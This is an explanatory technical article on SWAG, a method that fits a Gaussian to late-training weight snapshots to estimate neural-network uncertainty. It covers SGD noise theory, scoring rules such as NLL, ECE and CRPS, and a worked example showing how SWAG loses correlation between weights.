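# SWAG: estimating a neural network's weight uncertainty from saved training snapshots, and how many snapshots it needs

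## Weight uncertainty, saved snapshots and the measures used to judge them

SWAG (Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian) estimates how uncertain a neural network's weights are and, through them, how uncertain its predictions are. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as an addition to ordinary training that takes little extra computation. Late in training, the method saves snapshots, which are copies of all the network's weights, and fits a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution to them. To make a prediction, it draws new sets of weights from that Gaussian, runs the network once with each set and averages the outputs. Users need to know how many snapshots the fit needs before they can rely on the resulting uncertainty, and whether that number still holds when the network has only a few dozen examples to learn from.

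### Training by small random steps

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on a small network that takes eight input numbers, passes them through two layers of 64 units, and returns a predicted mean and the logarithm of a predicted variance. This network has 4,866 weights, including the constant terms. Large image classifiers have millions. The symbol θ stands for the vector of all d weights in a network.

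Training means finding weights that make a loss small. The loss measures how badly the network fits its n training examples, and it is an average of one term per example:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) lowers this loss in small steps. At each step the program picks a minibatch of B examples at random, computes the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

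θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the minibatch

The learning rate η sets the step length. An epoch is one pass through the training set and takes n/B steps, so 200 examples in minibatches of 20 take ten steps.

Each SGD step is noisy because the gradient of a minibatch differs from the gradient of the full loss. Practitioners usually shrink the learning rate towards the end of training so that the noise dies away and the weights settle. If they hold the rate constant instead, SGD moves towards a minimum and then bounces around in its vicinity, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) describes. Snapshots from this last stretch of training, the collection phase, therefore differ from one another, and SWAG estimates uncertainty from those differences.

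### From one best weight vector to an average over many

Why should anyone want a distribution over weights, when training already delivers one good weight vector? With 4,866 weights and 30 training examples, a great many weight vectors fit the data about equally well, and they disagree about inputs that the data do not cover. Bayesian statistics has a standard way of keeping all of them in play. It starts from a prior, p(θ), a probability distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before anyone has seen the data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. The likelihood, p(data | θ), is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to the outcomes in the training set. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data:

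p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) p(θ) / p(data)

If each example's loss is its negative log-likelihood plus a 1/n share of the negative log-prior, as Mandt and colleagues assume, then the losses of all n examples add up to n·L(θ) = −log p(data | θ) − log p(θ), where L(θ) is the average loss. The posterior is therefore proportional to exp(−n·L(θ)), and the weights with the lowest loss are its peak, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The peak gets sharper as n grows. If a single weight has loss ½a(θ − θ̂)² near the minimum, where θ̂ is the best value and a the curvature, its posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/(n·a), so a hundred times as many examples, at the same curvature, make the standard deviation ten times smaller.

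Ordinary prediction uses the peak alone and ignores the width. The Bayesian model average uses every weight vector in proportion to its posterior probability:

p(y | x, data) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | data) dθ ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

The right-hand side is a Monte Carlo approximation, in which we draw S weight vectors θₛ from the posterior, compute a prediction with each and take the mean. Suppose the single best network gives a scan a 0.97 probability of being malignant, while five draws give 0.97, 0.90, 0.78, 0.55 and 0.30, which average 0.70. "Malignant" is still the more likely answer, but a doctor might well treat a 0.70 differently from a 0.97.

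For a numerical outcome, the same averaging widens the predicted range. If two sampled networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.25, the average prediction has mean 2 and variance 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The 0.25 is the noise each network predicts in the outcome (aleatoric uncertainty), and the 1 comes from disagreement between the networks (epistemic uncertainty). Only the epistemic part shrinks as data accumulate. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, warn that the split depends on the chosen model and input features, so variability that is aleatoric under one model can be epistemic under another.

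Computing the posterior exactly is feasible only for the simplest networks, because it requires integrating over all d weights at once. Practical methods replace it with a distribution that is easier to sample from. SWAG uses a Gaussian fitted to the snapshots, and its predictions can be only as good as that approximation.

### Four numbers that all pass for "sample size"

In work on SWAG, "sample size" can mean any of four counts, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about what a larger sample would fix. For example, a program might train the 4,866-weight network described earlier on 200 examples for 300 epochs, with minibatches of 20. It saves one snapshot per epoch, only during the last 100 epochs. It keeps the 20 most recent deviations, each a snapshot minus the running mean of the snapshots, as the columns of a 4,866-by-20 deviation matrix. At prediction time it draws 30 weight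 vectors.

| Symbol | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| n | training examples | 200 |
| T | snapshots collected | 100 |
| K | most recent snapshot deviations kept for the low-rank part of the covariance | 20 |
| S | weight vectors drawn from the fitted Gaussian to make a prediction | 30 |
| d | weights in the network | 4,866 |
| B | examples in one SGD step | 20 |

Of the four, only n changes how much uncertainty there is to estimate. T and K affect how well the Gaussian describes the region that SGD visited, and S affects how precisely the average reproduces that Gaussian's predictions. Raising S takes the least compute, but its benefit is the easiest to overestimate. If the predicted probability for an input has a standard deviation of 0.2 across draws, the average over 30 draws has a standard error of 0.2/√30, or about 0.037, and 120 draws halve it. Ten thousand draws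 would nearly eliminate this error, but they wouldn't correct errors from fitting the Gaussian to too few snapshots. Taking T = 100 snapshots also doesn't provide 100 independent pieces of evidence, because training continues from each snapshot to the next.

In their CIFAR image-classification experiments, Maddox and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and saved one snapshot per epoch after epoch 160, so T was about 140, and S was 30. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, they started from pretrained networks and saved four snapshots per epoch for ten epochs, so T was 40 and S was again 30. The same symbols have different meanings across papers, which makes them easy to misread. Mandt and colleagues use S for the minibatch size. Maddox and colleagues use T for steps, epochs and draws in different formulas. The "T = 50" of Zhan and colleagues is a number of draws, which is S = 50 in the notation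 above.

### Scoring an uncertain prediction

A method that outputs probabilities needs a score that measures those probabilities as well as accuracy. The most common is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average over test examples of −log p(y | x), where y is the observed outcome. Lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class adds 0.105 to the sum being averaged, 0.5 adds 0.693, and 0.01 adds 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the result. For a Bayesian model average, the probabilities from different weight draws are averaged before taking the logarithm. Two draws that give the correct class 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5, for an NLL of 0.693, whereas the mean of their separate NLLs is 1.20. Averaging over draws that disagree can therefore improve the NLL even when no single draw is better.

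Expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. The evaluator sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and another holds 40 with a mean confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Maddox and colleagues used 20 such bins for their reliability diagrams, which plot these gaps. A low ECE alone is weak evidence of a good model. For example, with ten equally common classes, a classifier that guesses at random and always reports a confidence of 0.1 has an ECE of about zero.

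That trick does not work on NLL because NLL is a strictly proper score. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the outcome's true distribution. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecast of 0.70 has an expected NLL of 0.61, while an overconfident forecast of 0.99 has an expected NLL of 1.39.

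For numerical outcomes a second strictly proper score is available, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Matheson and Winkler described in 1976, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). If F(z) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z, and y is the actual outcome, then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

where 1{z ≥ y} is 0 below the outcome and 1 from there on. The result is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value with no spread it equals the absolute error. CRPS and NLL can react very differently to the same mistake. Let the prediction miss by 0.4. With a Gaussian forecast of standard deviation 0.4, NLL is 0.50 and CRPS 0.24. With an overconfident standard deviation of 0.05, CRPS rises to 0.37 and NLL jumps to 29.9. This helps to explain why Zhan and colleagues, who retrained every method on 50 random training subsets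 of each size, found CRPS much steadier than NLL from one subset to the next. They made it their main measure.

The remaining two measures concern intervals. A 90 per cent prediction interval should contain the outcome nine times in ten. Coverage is the share of test outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and interval width is the average distance between the two ends. The two measures need to be read together. Suppose two methods predict the temperatures of ten rooms. One gives each room its own interval two degrees wide, and nine of the ten intervals contain the room's temperature. The other gives every room the same interval, 0 to 24 °C, which also contains nine of the temperatures because one room is at 25. Both methods have a coverage of 0.90, but the second method's intervals don't distinguish one room from another. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting,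 Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) turned this into a rule for judging forecasts, which is that they should be as sharp (narrow) as possible, subject to calibration.

Real methods can also have similar coverage but very different interval widths. On the synthetic data of Zhan and colleagues, with n = 30, SWAG's 90 per cent intervals had a coverage of 0.915, counting only the training runs that converged. Conformal prediction, which sets its intervals from the errors on examples kept out of training, had a coverage of 0.919. But SWAG's intervals were 7.98 wide on average, and the conformal ones were 2.21. CRPS reflects this difference, at 1.40 for SWAG and 0.31 for a Gaussian matched to the conformal intervals.

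### Where the method came from

Averaging the weights that SGD passes through long predates deep learning. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, trace it to Ruppert in 1988 and to Polyak and Juditsky in 1992, who studied convex problems, where the loss has no separate valleys to get stuck in. Kushner and Yin (1997), in *Averaging of the Iterates*, loosely summarize the 1992 result: if the step size shrinks slowly enough, the running average converges at the best possible rate. That work used averaging to get a better single answer and treated the scatter around the average as noise to remove.

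In 2017, Mandt, Hoffman and Blei showed that, under simplifying assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate ends up sampling from a Gaussian around the minimum, and that one can choose the learning rate and minibatch size to bring this Gaussian close to the posterior. A year later, Izmailov and colleagues applied averaging to modern deep networks with stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which runs SGD at a high constant or cyclical learning rate and uses the mean of the snapshots as a single model. Their plots suggested that SGD stays near the edge of a region of good weights and that the mean lies nearer the middle. Ten epochs of SWA on ImageNet improved the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, by 0.8 per cent.

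SWAG keeps SWA's mean and adds a covariance estimated from the same snapshots, so the extra resource it needs during training is mostly memory. Prediction takes S runs of the network, compared with one for SWA. Maddox and colleagues found that the assumptions behind the 2017 theory do not hold for deep networks. However, the posterior around the SWA solution still looked close to Gaussian in the few directions along which SGD had moved.

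## Why the weights visited by SGD can resemble draws from a posterior

The weights that SGD passes through late in training can scatter about as widely as the posterior does, even though the SGD update rule doesn't involve a posterior. The rule only lowers a loss, and its only randomness is the choice of examples for each minibatch. A model with a single weight is enough to show when this resemblance holds and when it fails.

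### The one-weight case

Suppose that the average loss near its minimum is L(θ) = hθ²/2, where h is the curvature and the minimum lies at θ = 0. The gradient of the full loss is hθ. A single example's gradient differs from this by a random error with mean zero and variance c. If the program draws the B examples of a minibatch independently, the error of their average, ξ, has variance c/B. One SGD step is then

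θ ← θ − η(hθ + ξ) = (1 − ηh)θ − ηξ

The factor 1 − ηh pulls the weight towards the minimum, and ξ knocks it away again. After many steps the two effects balance and the variance V of the weight stops changing. Because ξ is independent of θ, the balance is

V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²c/B

which gives

V = ηc / (Bh(2 − ηh))

The formula holds only for learning rates below 2/h. Above that, each step moves the weight farther from the minimum, and it diverges. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Liu, Ziyin and Ueda, 2020) derives the version for many weights, and *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) contains the one-weight formula.

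Under a flat prior, which treats all values of θ as equally plausible in advance, the posterior is the Gaussian described earlier, here with its centre at zero and variance 1/(nh). SGD's scatter also has its centre at zero, so the two distributions match if their variances do. For small steps, 2 − ηh is close to 2 and V is about ηc/(2Bh). Setting this equal to 1/(nh) gives the matching learning rate:

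η = 2B/(nc)

The table works this out for h = c = 1 and B = 10, using the exact formula for V.

| Training examples n | Learning rate η | Variance of SGD's weight | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.0020 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 0.67 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

With 500 examples the matching rate is 0.04, and weights recorded during training at that rate would be very close to posterior draws. With 30 examples the posterior is much wider, but SGD's scatter at the same rate is unchanged because V does not depend on n. Keeping the rate at 0.04 therefore makes the variance about 16 times too small and the standard deviation four times too small. The matching formula gives a rate of 0.67 instead, but its approximation fails for steps that large. At this rate 2 − ηh is 1.33, and the variance is 50% too large. For a single weight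 the exact matching rate is η = 2B/(nc + Bh), which is 0.5 here. But this rate depends on h, and a real network's loss has different curvature in different directions.

### Shuffling, full batches and perfect fits

Real training programs shuffle the training set and go through it once per epoch instead of drawing examples independently. *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) gives the variance of a minibatch's error in this case as (c/B)(1 − B/n), which is zero when B = n. Full-batch training uses the exact gradient at every step, so the weight settles at the minimum. The late snapshots are then identical, and SWAG estimates zero variance from them. This happens with 30 training examples and a minibatch size of 32. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes full-batch training as the zero-temperature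 limit of SGD as a sampler, where temperature measures how wide the sampled distribution is compared with the posterior. The 30-example run at η = 0.04 has a temperature of about 1/16.

Shuffling also makes the gradient errors cancel, because the minibatches of one epoch together contain every example once and their errors add up to zero. A program that saves one snapshot per epoch normally saves it at the end, when the cancellation is complete. In the one-weight example with 500 examples and η = 0.04, the end-of-epoch weights have a variance of 0.0005, a quarter of the posterior's. With 30 examples, an epoch has only three minibatches, and at the same learning rate the variance is about 0.000002, roughly 15,000 times smaller than the posterior's. In a real network the cancellation is less complete, because the gradient errors change as the weights move, but it still lowers the variance.

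SGD's noise can disappear even with small minibatches. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) points out that if the network reaches zero training loss, every example's gradient is zero, and so is c. Large networks can come close to zero loss on small training sets. The posterior doesn't shrink along with the noise, because many other weight vectors fit the same few examples equally well.

### The general result and its four assumptions

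Mandt and colleagues carried the argument over to d weights. The Hessian H, which is the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, takes the place of h. The covariance matrix C of the per-example gradients takes the place of c. Their analysis needs four assumptions:

- The error of a minibatch gradient is Gaussian, with covariance C/B.
- C is constant over the region that SGD visits and has full rank, so the noise pushes the weights in every direction.
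- The learning rate is small enough to treat the steps as continuous motion.
- The loss is quadratic in that region and curves upwards in every direction.

The weights then settle into a Gaussian distribution whose covariance Σ solves

HΣ + ΣH = (η/B)C

Mandt and colleagues looked for the learning rate that brings this Gaussian closest to the posterior. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The best rate is

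η* = 2 · (B/n) · (d / tr C)

where tr C, the trace of C, is the sum of the noise variances of all d weights. So tr C/d is the average noise variance, and the formula is the one-weight rule with that average in place of c.

If H and C have the same axes, SGD's variance along each axis equals the posterior variance times that axis's noise variance, divided by the average noise variance. The two variances therefore match only along axes where the noise variance equals the average. For example, if the noise variances along two axes are 1.9 and 0.1, their average is 1, so SGD's variance is 1.9 times the posterior variance along the first axis and a tenth of it along the second.

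The size of this mismatch depends on the data. Mandt and colleagues fitted linear regressions to a wine-quality dataset (4,898 examples, 11 features) and a protein-structure dataset (45,730 examples, 8 features). With the best single learning rate, the KL divergence from the posterior was 18.7 for wine and 1,000.9 for protein. When they replaced the single rate with a full matrix of rates proportional to C⁻¹, the divergence fell to 0.7 and 1.8. That matrix has d² entries, about 24 million for the 4,866-weight network and a trillion for a network with a million weights. SWAG runs ordinary SGD with one rate for all weights, so the mismatch remains.

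Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, which changes the size of the scatter of the weights but not its shape. With the usual fraction of 0.9, the variance is about ten times what it would be without momentum at the same learning rate.

### Whether the scatter has the right shape

A posterior is wider in directions where the loss is flatter. Maddox and colleagues illustrated how SGD can reproduce this with the two-weight loss (x + y)² + 0.05(x − y)², whose curvature is 4 in the steepest direction and 0.2 in the flattest. When they added equally strong noise to the gradient in all directions, SGD traced out the correct ellipse. This is because, when the noise covariance C is c times the identity matrix I, the covariance equation gives Σ = (ηc/2B)H⁻¹, which has the same shape as the posterior covariance (1/n)H⁻¹. In both, the variance in the flat direction is 20 times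 the variance in the steep one.

Minibatch noise, however, is usually stronger in steep directions. In the ideal case, where the model describes the data correctly and the training set is large, C equals H at the minimum, and the equation gives Σ = (η/2B)I. On the same two-weight loss, the snapshots would then form a circle whose size depends only on the learning rate and the minibatch size, while the posterior would still be a long ellipse. This is a worse problem for SWAG than a badly chosen learning rate, because rescaling can correct the size of the scatter but not its shape.

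Averaging can recover it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start from the classical results on averaged SGD, which apply to strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses and a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable pace. After n examples, the average of the iterates (the weight vectors after each step) misses the true minimum by an approximately Gaussian error with covariance

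(1/n) H⁻¹CH⁻¹

Statisticians call this a sandwich covariance, because C sits between two copies of H⁻¹. When C = H, it reduces to (1/n)H⁻¹, the covariance in the Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior and takes its width from the curvature there. According to Chen and colleagues, the two covariances agree when the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a model that could have generated the data. If a linear regression assumes a noise variance of 1 but the real noise variance is 4, then C = 4H, and the sandwich covariance is four times the Laplace one.

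Maddox and colleagues used this connection to justify SWAG as a Laplace approximation computed from samples. I think that goes further than the result allows, because the sandwich formula describes the average of many iterates, while a snapshot is a single iterate from a run at a constant learning rate. With one weight and c = h, a single iterate has a variance of about η/(2B), which depends on the learning rate. The average over a long run of n independently drawn examples has a variance of about 1/(nh), regardless of the learning rate. Mandt and colleagues used this difference to build a sampler that treats the average of each epoch's iterates as one posterior draw. On a synthetic regression with 10,000 examples and ten features, the sampler's covariance closely resembled the true posterior's. Maddox and colleagues also tried estimating the covariance from averaged stretches of iterates,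 but saw no improvement.

### Testing the assumptions on image classifiers

Maddox and colleagues then checked Mandt's assumptions on deep networks. They measured the gradient noise of image classifiers, including VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, during training on CIFAR-100 and used it to compute η*, with a correction for momentum. The predicted rate was about 4, compared with about 0.1 in practice. Even the lowest predictions, between 1 and 3, were at least ten times the usual rate. Taken at face value, these results imply that the weights SGD visits at ordinary learning rates are spread far too narrowly to match the posterior.

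Their explanation was that the noise in such large networks pushes the weights in far fewer than d directions, so C does not have full rank and the d in the formula is too large. They suggested replacing it with the rank of the noise or an effective number of weights. Another part of the theory held up better, since the total noise, tr C, stayed almost constant while the learning rate was constant, although individual entries of C may still have changed.

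The assumption of a quadratic loss failed for a trained PreResNet-164. The eigenvalues of its Hessian, which are the curvatures of the loss along the Hessian's principal axes, ranged from −272 to 3,580. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downwards along that axis, so there is no Gaussian of variance 1/(nh) for SGD to match in that direction.

To answer their own objection, Maddox and colleagues examined the loss along the directions SGD had visited. For a PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, they computed the main axes of the SWAG covariance, moved away from the SWA solution along each axis, and plotted the training loss with its weight-decay penalty, which equals the negative log-posterior up to scale and a constant. The loss rose slowly along axes where SWAG's variance was large and quickly where it was small. In the plane of the two largest axes, and in the plane of the third and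 fourth, the loss contours lined up with SWAG's ellipses. The plots for VGG-16 were similar. SWAG-Diagonal, which ignores correlations between weights, had almost no variance along these axes.

These plots are the best evidence that the snapshots contain information about the posterior's shape, but they cover only a handful of directions and test only relative widths. The overall scale still depends on the learning rate, which Maddox and colleagues suggest choosing by the likelihood on validation data. The scale therefore has to be tuned, which uses up examples that are scarce in a small dataset.

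They also conceded that SWAG probably underestimates the variance along random directions. If SGD has explored 20 directions in a network with a million weights, the explored subspace contains on average 0.002 per cent of a random direction's squared length.

### Flat directions and drift

The one-weight formula breaks down when h is zero, because V becomes infinite. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, worked from the discrete update and concluded that the variance in nearly flat directions keeps growing in proportion to the number of steps. In steep directions it levels off at a value that is proportional to the learning rate and does not depend on the curvature, so the scatter there is again round.

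In a test of the steep case, 50 SGD runs of a language model with 6.6 million weights started from the same point. Their spread levelled off at nearly the same value in all of the 20 steepest directions, and that value rose in proportion to the learning rate. If flat directions behave as the theory predicts, SWAG's variance there depends on how long the collection phase lasts. In steep directions it depends on the learning rate, and neither setting reflects how tightly the data constrain the weights.

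Ignashin and colleagues also let the curvature vary between minibatches, which widens the scatter further. In the one-weight case with 30 examples and η = 0.67, a curvature variance of 0.5 between minibatches would raise V from 0.050 to 0.067, twice the posterior variance.

Their analysis assumes that SGD draws examples with replacement. Kühn and Rosenow instead studied training that shuffles the examples each epoch. They trained LeNet, a small image classifier with about 137,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, then recorded its weights for 20 more epochs and measured their variance along the 5,000 steepest directions. Above a threshold curvature, the variance was roughly the same in every direction. Below it, the variance was proportional to the curvature, so flatter directions had less variance, whereas a posterior has more variance in flatter directions.

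Drift may partly explain why SWAG's variance was largest where the loss was flattest in the plots by Maddox and colleagues. Kühn and Rosenow found that the weights kept moving steadily after the loss had stabilized, and they subtracted this movement before computing variances, but SWAG does not. A steady drift can carry the weights far in directions where the loss changes little, and SWAG would count that distance as variance. If so, the pattern in the plots comes partly from drift, and less from SGD having settled into a stationary distribution. Published comparisons do not appear to have tested this directly on SWAG.

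### Heavy tails and singular posteriors

Other recent work questions whether a Gaussian is the right family of distributions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review studies in which gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large errors occur more often than a Gaussian allows. Heavy-tailed noise would let the weights make occasional long jumps, which a Gaussian fitted to a few dozen snapshots would represent badly. Researchers disagree about the cause, with some attributing the heavy tails to noise whose strength changes with the weights and others, for language models, to the very uneven frequencies of words.

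Huang and Deng also describe steady states in which the weights keep circulating after the loss has settled, because the noise depends on both direction and position. The resulting distribution need not be the posterior at any temperature.

Another difficulty is that a neural network's loss rarely has isolated minima. Many weight vectors produce the same predictions, so the low-loss weights form connected surfaces, with some points more degenerate than others. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with Bayesian inference in such models. The posterior concentrates around the most singular points, according to *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), but there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to do the same. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD, unlike a Bayesian learner,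 can get stuck along a degenerate direction.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD's local steady state is a tempered posterior (one at a different temperature), adjusted for how easily SGD can reach each region. To test this, they trained many identical small networks on a synthetic two-class dataset and grouped the solutions into clusters. SGD ended in one cluster more often than the approximate posterior predicted. After their correction, the two distributions nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

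That number makes the agreement look more impressive than it is, because they chose the length scale in the correction by checking how well it fitted the SGD results. The experiment also compared many separate training runs, whereas SWAG's snapshots come from a single run. Even a perfect fit to those snapshots would describe the weights around one solution, but not how the posterior divides its probability among different solutions.

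## How SWAG turns snapshots into a Gaussian

SWAG summarizes its snapshots with a mean vector and a covariance matrix. In an example small enough to work by hand, with two weights and four snapshots, SWAG loses more than half of the correlation between the weights.

### Collecting the snapshots

Izmailov and colleagues start collecting snapshots from a network that is either fully trained or has used about three quarters of its training budget. They found that a constant learning rate explores faster than a cyclical one, but its individual snapshots predict worse than those taken at the low points of a cycle.

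SWAG collects snapshots at a constant learning rate. An example command in the code released by Maddox, Garipov and colleagues starts training VGG-16 at a rate of 0.05 and collects snapshots from epoch 161 at 0.01. For the pretrained ImageNet networks, the collection rate was 0.001. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, stays on throughout and acts as the prior.

SWAG usually takes one snapshot per epoch. In language-modelling experiments with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, Maddox and colleagues instead averaged the weights after every minibatch, because this greatly improved the results.

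Call the snapshots θ₁, θ₂, …, θ_T in the order of saving. After saving θᵢ, the program does four things:

1. It updates the running mean: θ̄ᵢ = ((i − 1)θ̄ᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ)/i.
2. It updates the running mean of squares, qᵢ = ((i − 1)qᵢ₋₁ + θᵢ²)/i, squaring each weight separately.
3. It appends the column θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ to the deviation matrix.
4. If the matrix now has more than K columns, it deletes the oldest.

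### The mean and the two parts of the covariance

At the end of the collection phase, the running mean is the SWA solution:

θ_SWA = (1/T) Σᵢ θᵢ

The diagonal part of the covariance holds one variance per weight, the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean:

Σ_diag = diag(q_T − θ_SWA²)

The low-rank part comes from the deviation matrix D̂, which holds the last K columns:

Σ_low-rank = (1/(K − 1)) D̂D̂ᵀ

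The low-rank part records how weights moved together, but it allows movement in at most K directions. The diagonal part lets every weight vary, but it contains no correlations. SWAG adds the two and halves the sum, which gives the Gaussian

N(θ_SWA, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank))

The sum of the two parts is halved because both contain each weight's variance, which would otherwise be counted twice. Maddox and colleagues also tried other factors, and one half did well in their test.

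The two parts cover different stretches of training. In the CIFAR runs, the diagonal part summarized about 140 snapshots and the low-rank part only the last 20. This difference matters if the weights drift, as Kühn and Rosenow found they do. Suppose a weight moves by δ every epoch for 140 epochs. Its snapshots have a variance of about 1,630δ², but the last 20 deviations give an estimate of about 4,420δ² because they are measured from a running mean that lags far behind the weight. SWAG averages the two, so its variance for that weight is 1.85 times the variance of the snapshots.

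### Drawing a weight vector

To draw a new weight vector θ̃, the program generates two lists of independent standard normal numbers, z₁ with d entries and z₂ with K entries, and computes

θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D̂z₂

Each number in z₁ changes a single weight, while each number in z₂ scales a whole stored deviation and so changes all d weights together, in the same proportions as SGD did during training.

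Drawing one set of weights takes about (K + 1)d multiplications. For the 4,866-weight network with K = 20, that is about 102,000, and the program doesn't need to build the full covariance matrix, which has 24 million entries. The same draw can be used for every test input.

SWAG needs far more memory than SWA. It stores the mean, the mean of squares and K deviation columns, a total of K + 2 vectors the size of the model. With K = 20 and 25 million weights of four bytes each, they take up 2.2 gigabytes, against 0.1 for the network itself. Izmailov and colleagues estimate that one extra copy takes about 10 per cent of training memory, because the activations (the outputs of the network's units) take up most of that memory. By that estimate, 22 copies on the graphics processor would need more than twice as much memory as training. But they can stay in ordinary memory, because the program uses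 them only when it saves a snapshot or draws weights.

SWAG with K = 20 takes less training time than a deep ensemble of five networks but needs more storage, because the ensemble stores only five copies of the weights. In one regression comparison in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), SWAG's stored state was about 3.6 times the size of a deep ensemble's.

### Four snapshots worked by hand

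Take a network with two weights, four snapshots and K = 4.

| Snapshot | Running mean | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The mean is (2, 2). The squares average 18/4 = 4.5 and 24/4 = 6, and subtracting the squared means, 4 and 4, leaves a diagonal part of (0.5, 2).

Multiplying the deviation matrix by its transpose gives [[1, 1], [1, 5]]. Dividing by K − 1 = 3 gives the low-rank part, [[0.333, 0.333], [0.333, 1.667]]. The SWAG covariance is half the sum of the two parts:

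½ · [[0.5 + 0.333, 0.333], [0.333, 2 + 1.667]] = [[0.417, 0.167], [0.167, 1.833]]

Suppose a draw uses the random numbers z₁ = (1, −1) and z₂ = (0.3, 1, 0.5, −0.2). The diagonal part moves the weights by (0.5, −1). In the low-rank part, 0.3 and −0.2 multiply zero columns, so D̂z₂ = 1·(1, 1) + 0.5·(0, 2) = (1, 2). Dividing by √6 gives (0.41, 0.82). Adding both parts to the mean weights gives the new weight vector (2.91, 1.82).

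### Where the correlation goes

The correlation between the two weights across the four snapshots is 0.5. In SWAG's Gaussian it is 0.167/√(0.417 × 1.833) = 0.19.

The snapshots deviate from the final mean by (−1, −2), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), and their sample covariance matrix is [[0.667, 0.667], [0.667, 2.667]]. SWAG's covariance between the weights is 0.167, a quarter of the 0.667 in that matrix. SWAG's factor of one half halves the covariance, and using the running mean instead of the final mean halves it again.

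The half factor is right for the variances because they appear in both parts. But the covariance between two weights appears only in the low-rank part, so halving the sum halves the covariance. If the example used deviations from the final mean and kept the half factor, the covariance matrix would be [[0.583, 0.333], [0.333, 2.333]], with a correlation of 0.29.

The running mean causes the rest of the loss. In the example, the snapshot (1, 0) produces all of the covariance, because it is the only one in which both weights differ from their final means. But its column in the deviation matrix is (0, 0), since the running mean of a single snapshot is that snapshot. The snapshot (3, 2) restores some of the covariance, because its deviation is (1, 1) from the running mean and (1, 0) from the final one. The products of the deviations add up to 1 instead of 2.

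Using the running mean also shrinks the columns, because the program includes each new snapshot in the mean before subtracting the mean from that snapshot. For snapshot i, the deviation from the updated mean is (i − 1)/i times the deviation from the previous mean, a factor of 0.5 for the second snapshot and 0.95 for the twentieth. This shrinkage fades as the collection phase gets longer, but the half factor still reduces a correlation of 0.8 to about 0.4, even with thousands of snapshots.

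Maddox and colleagues use the running mean because the final mean is unknown during training. But the program could store the last K snapshots themselves in the same amount of memory and subtract the final mean at the end. SciRS2, a Rust statistics library, does this, and it would give the correlation of 0.29 on the example.

### Whether the starting weights count

The formula for θ_SWA averages the T snapshots, but the pseudocode in the same paper also includes the starting weights θ₀. It initializes the running mean to θ₀ and averages this equally with the first snapshot, so after T snapshots the mean covers T + 1 weight vectors. The SWA pseudocode by Izmailov and colleagues starts the same way.

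The starting weights make up a fifth of the mean with four snapshots, but only 0.7 per cent with 140, which hardly matters. If the network in the example had started at (4, 2), the pseudocode would give a mean of (2.4, 2), and the variance of the first weight would rise from 0.5 to 1.04. The extra variance comes from the distance between the starting point and the region that SGD reached later.

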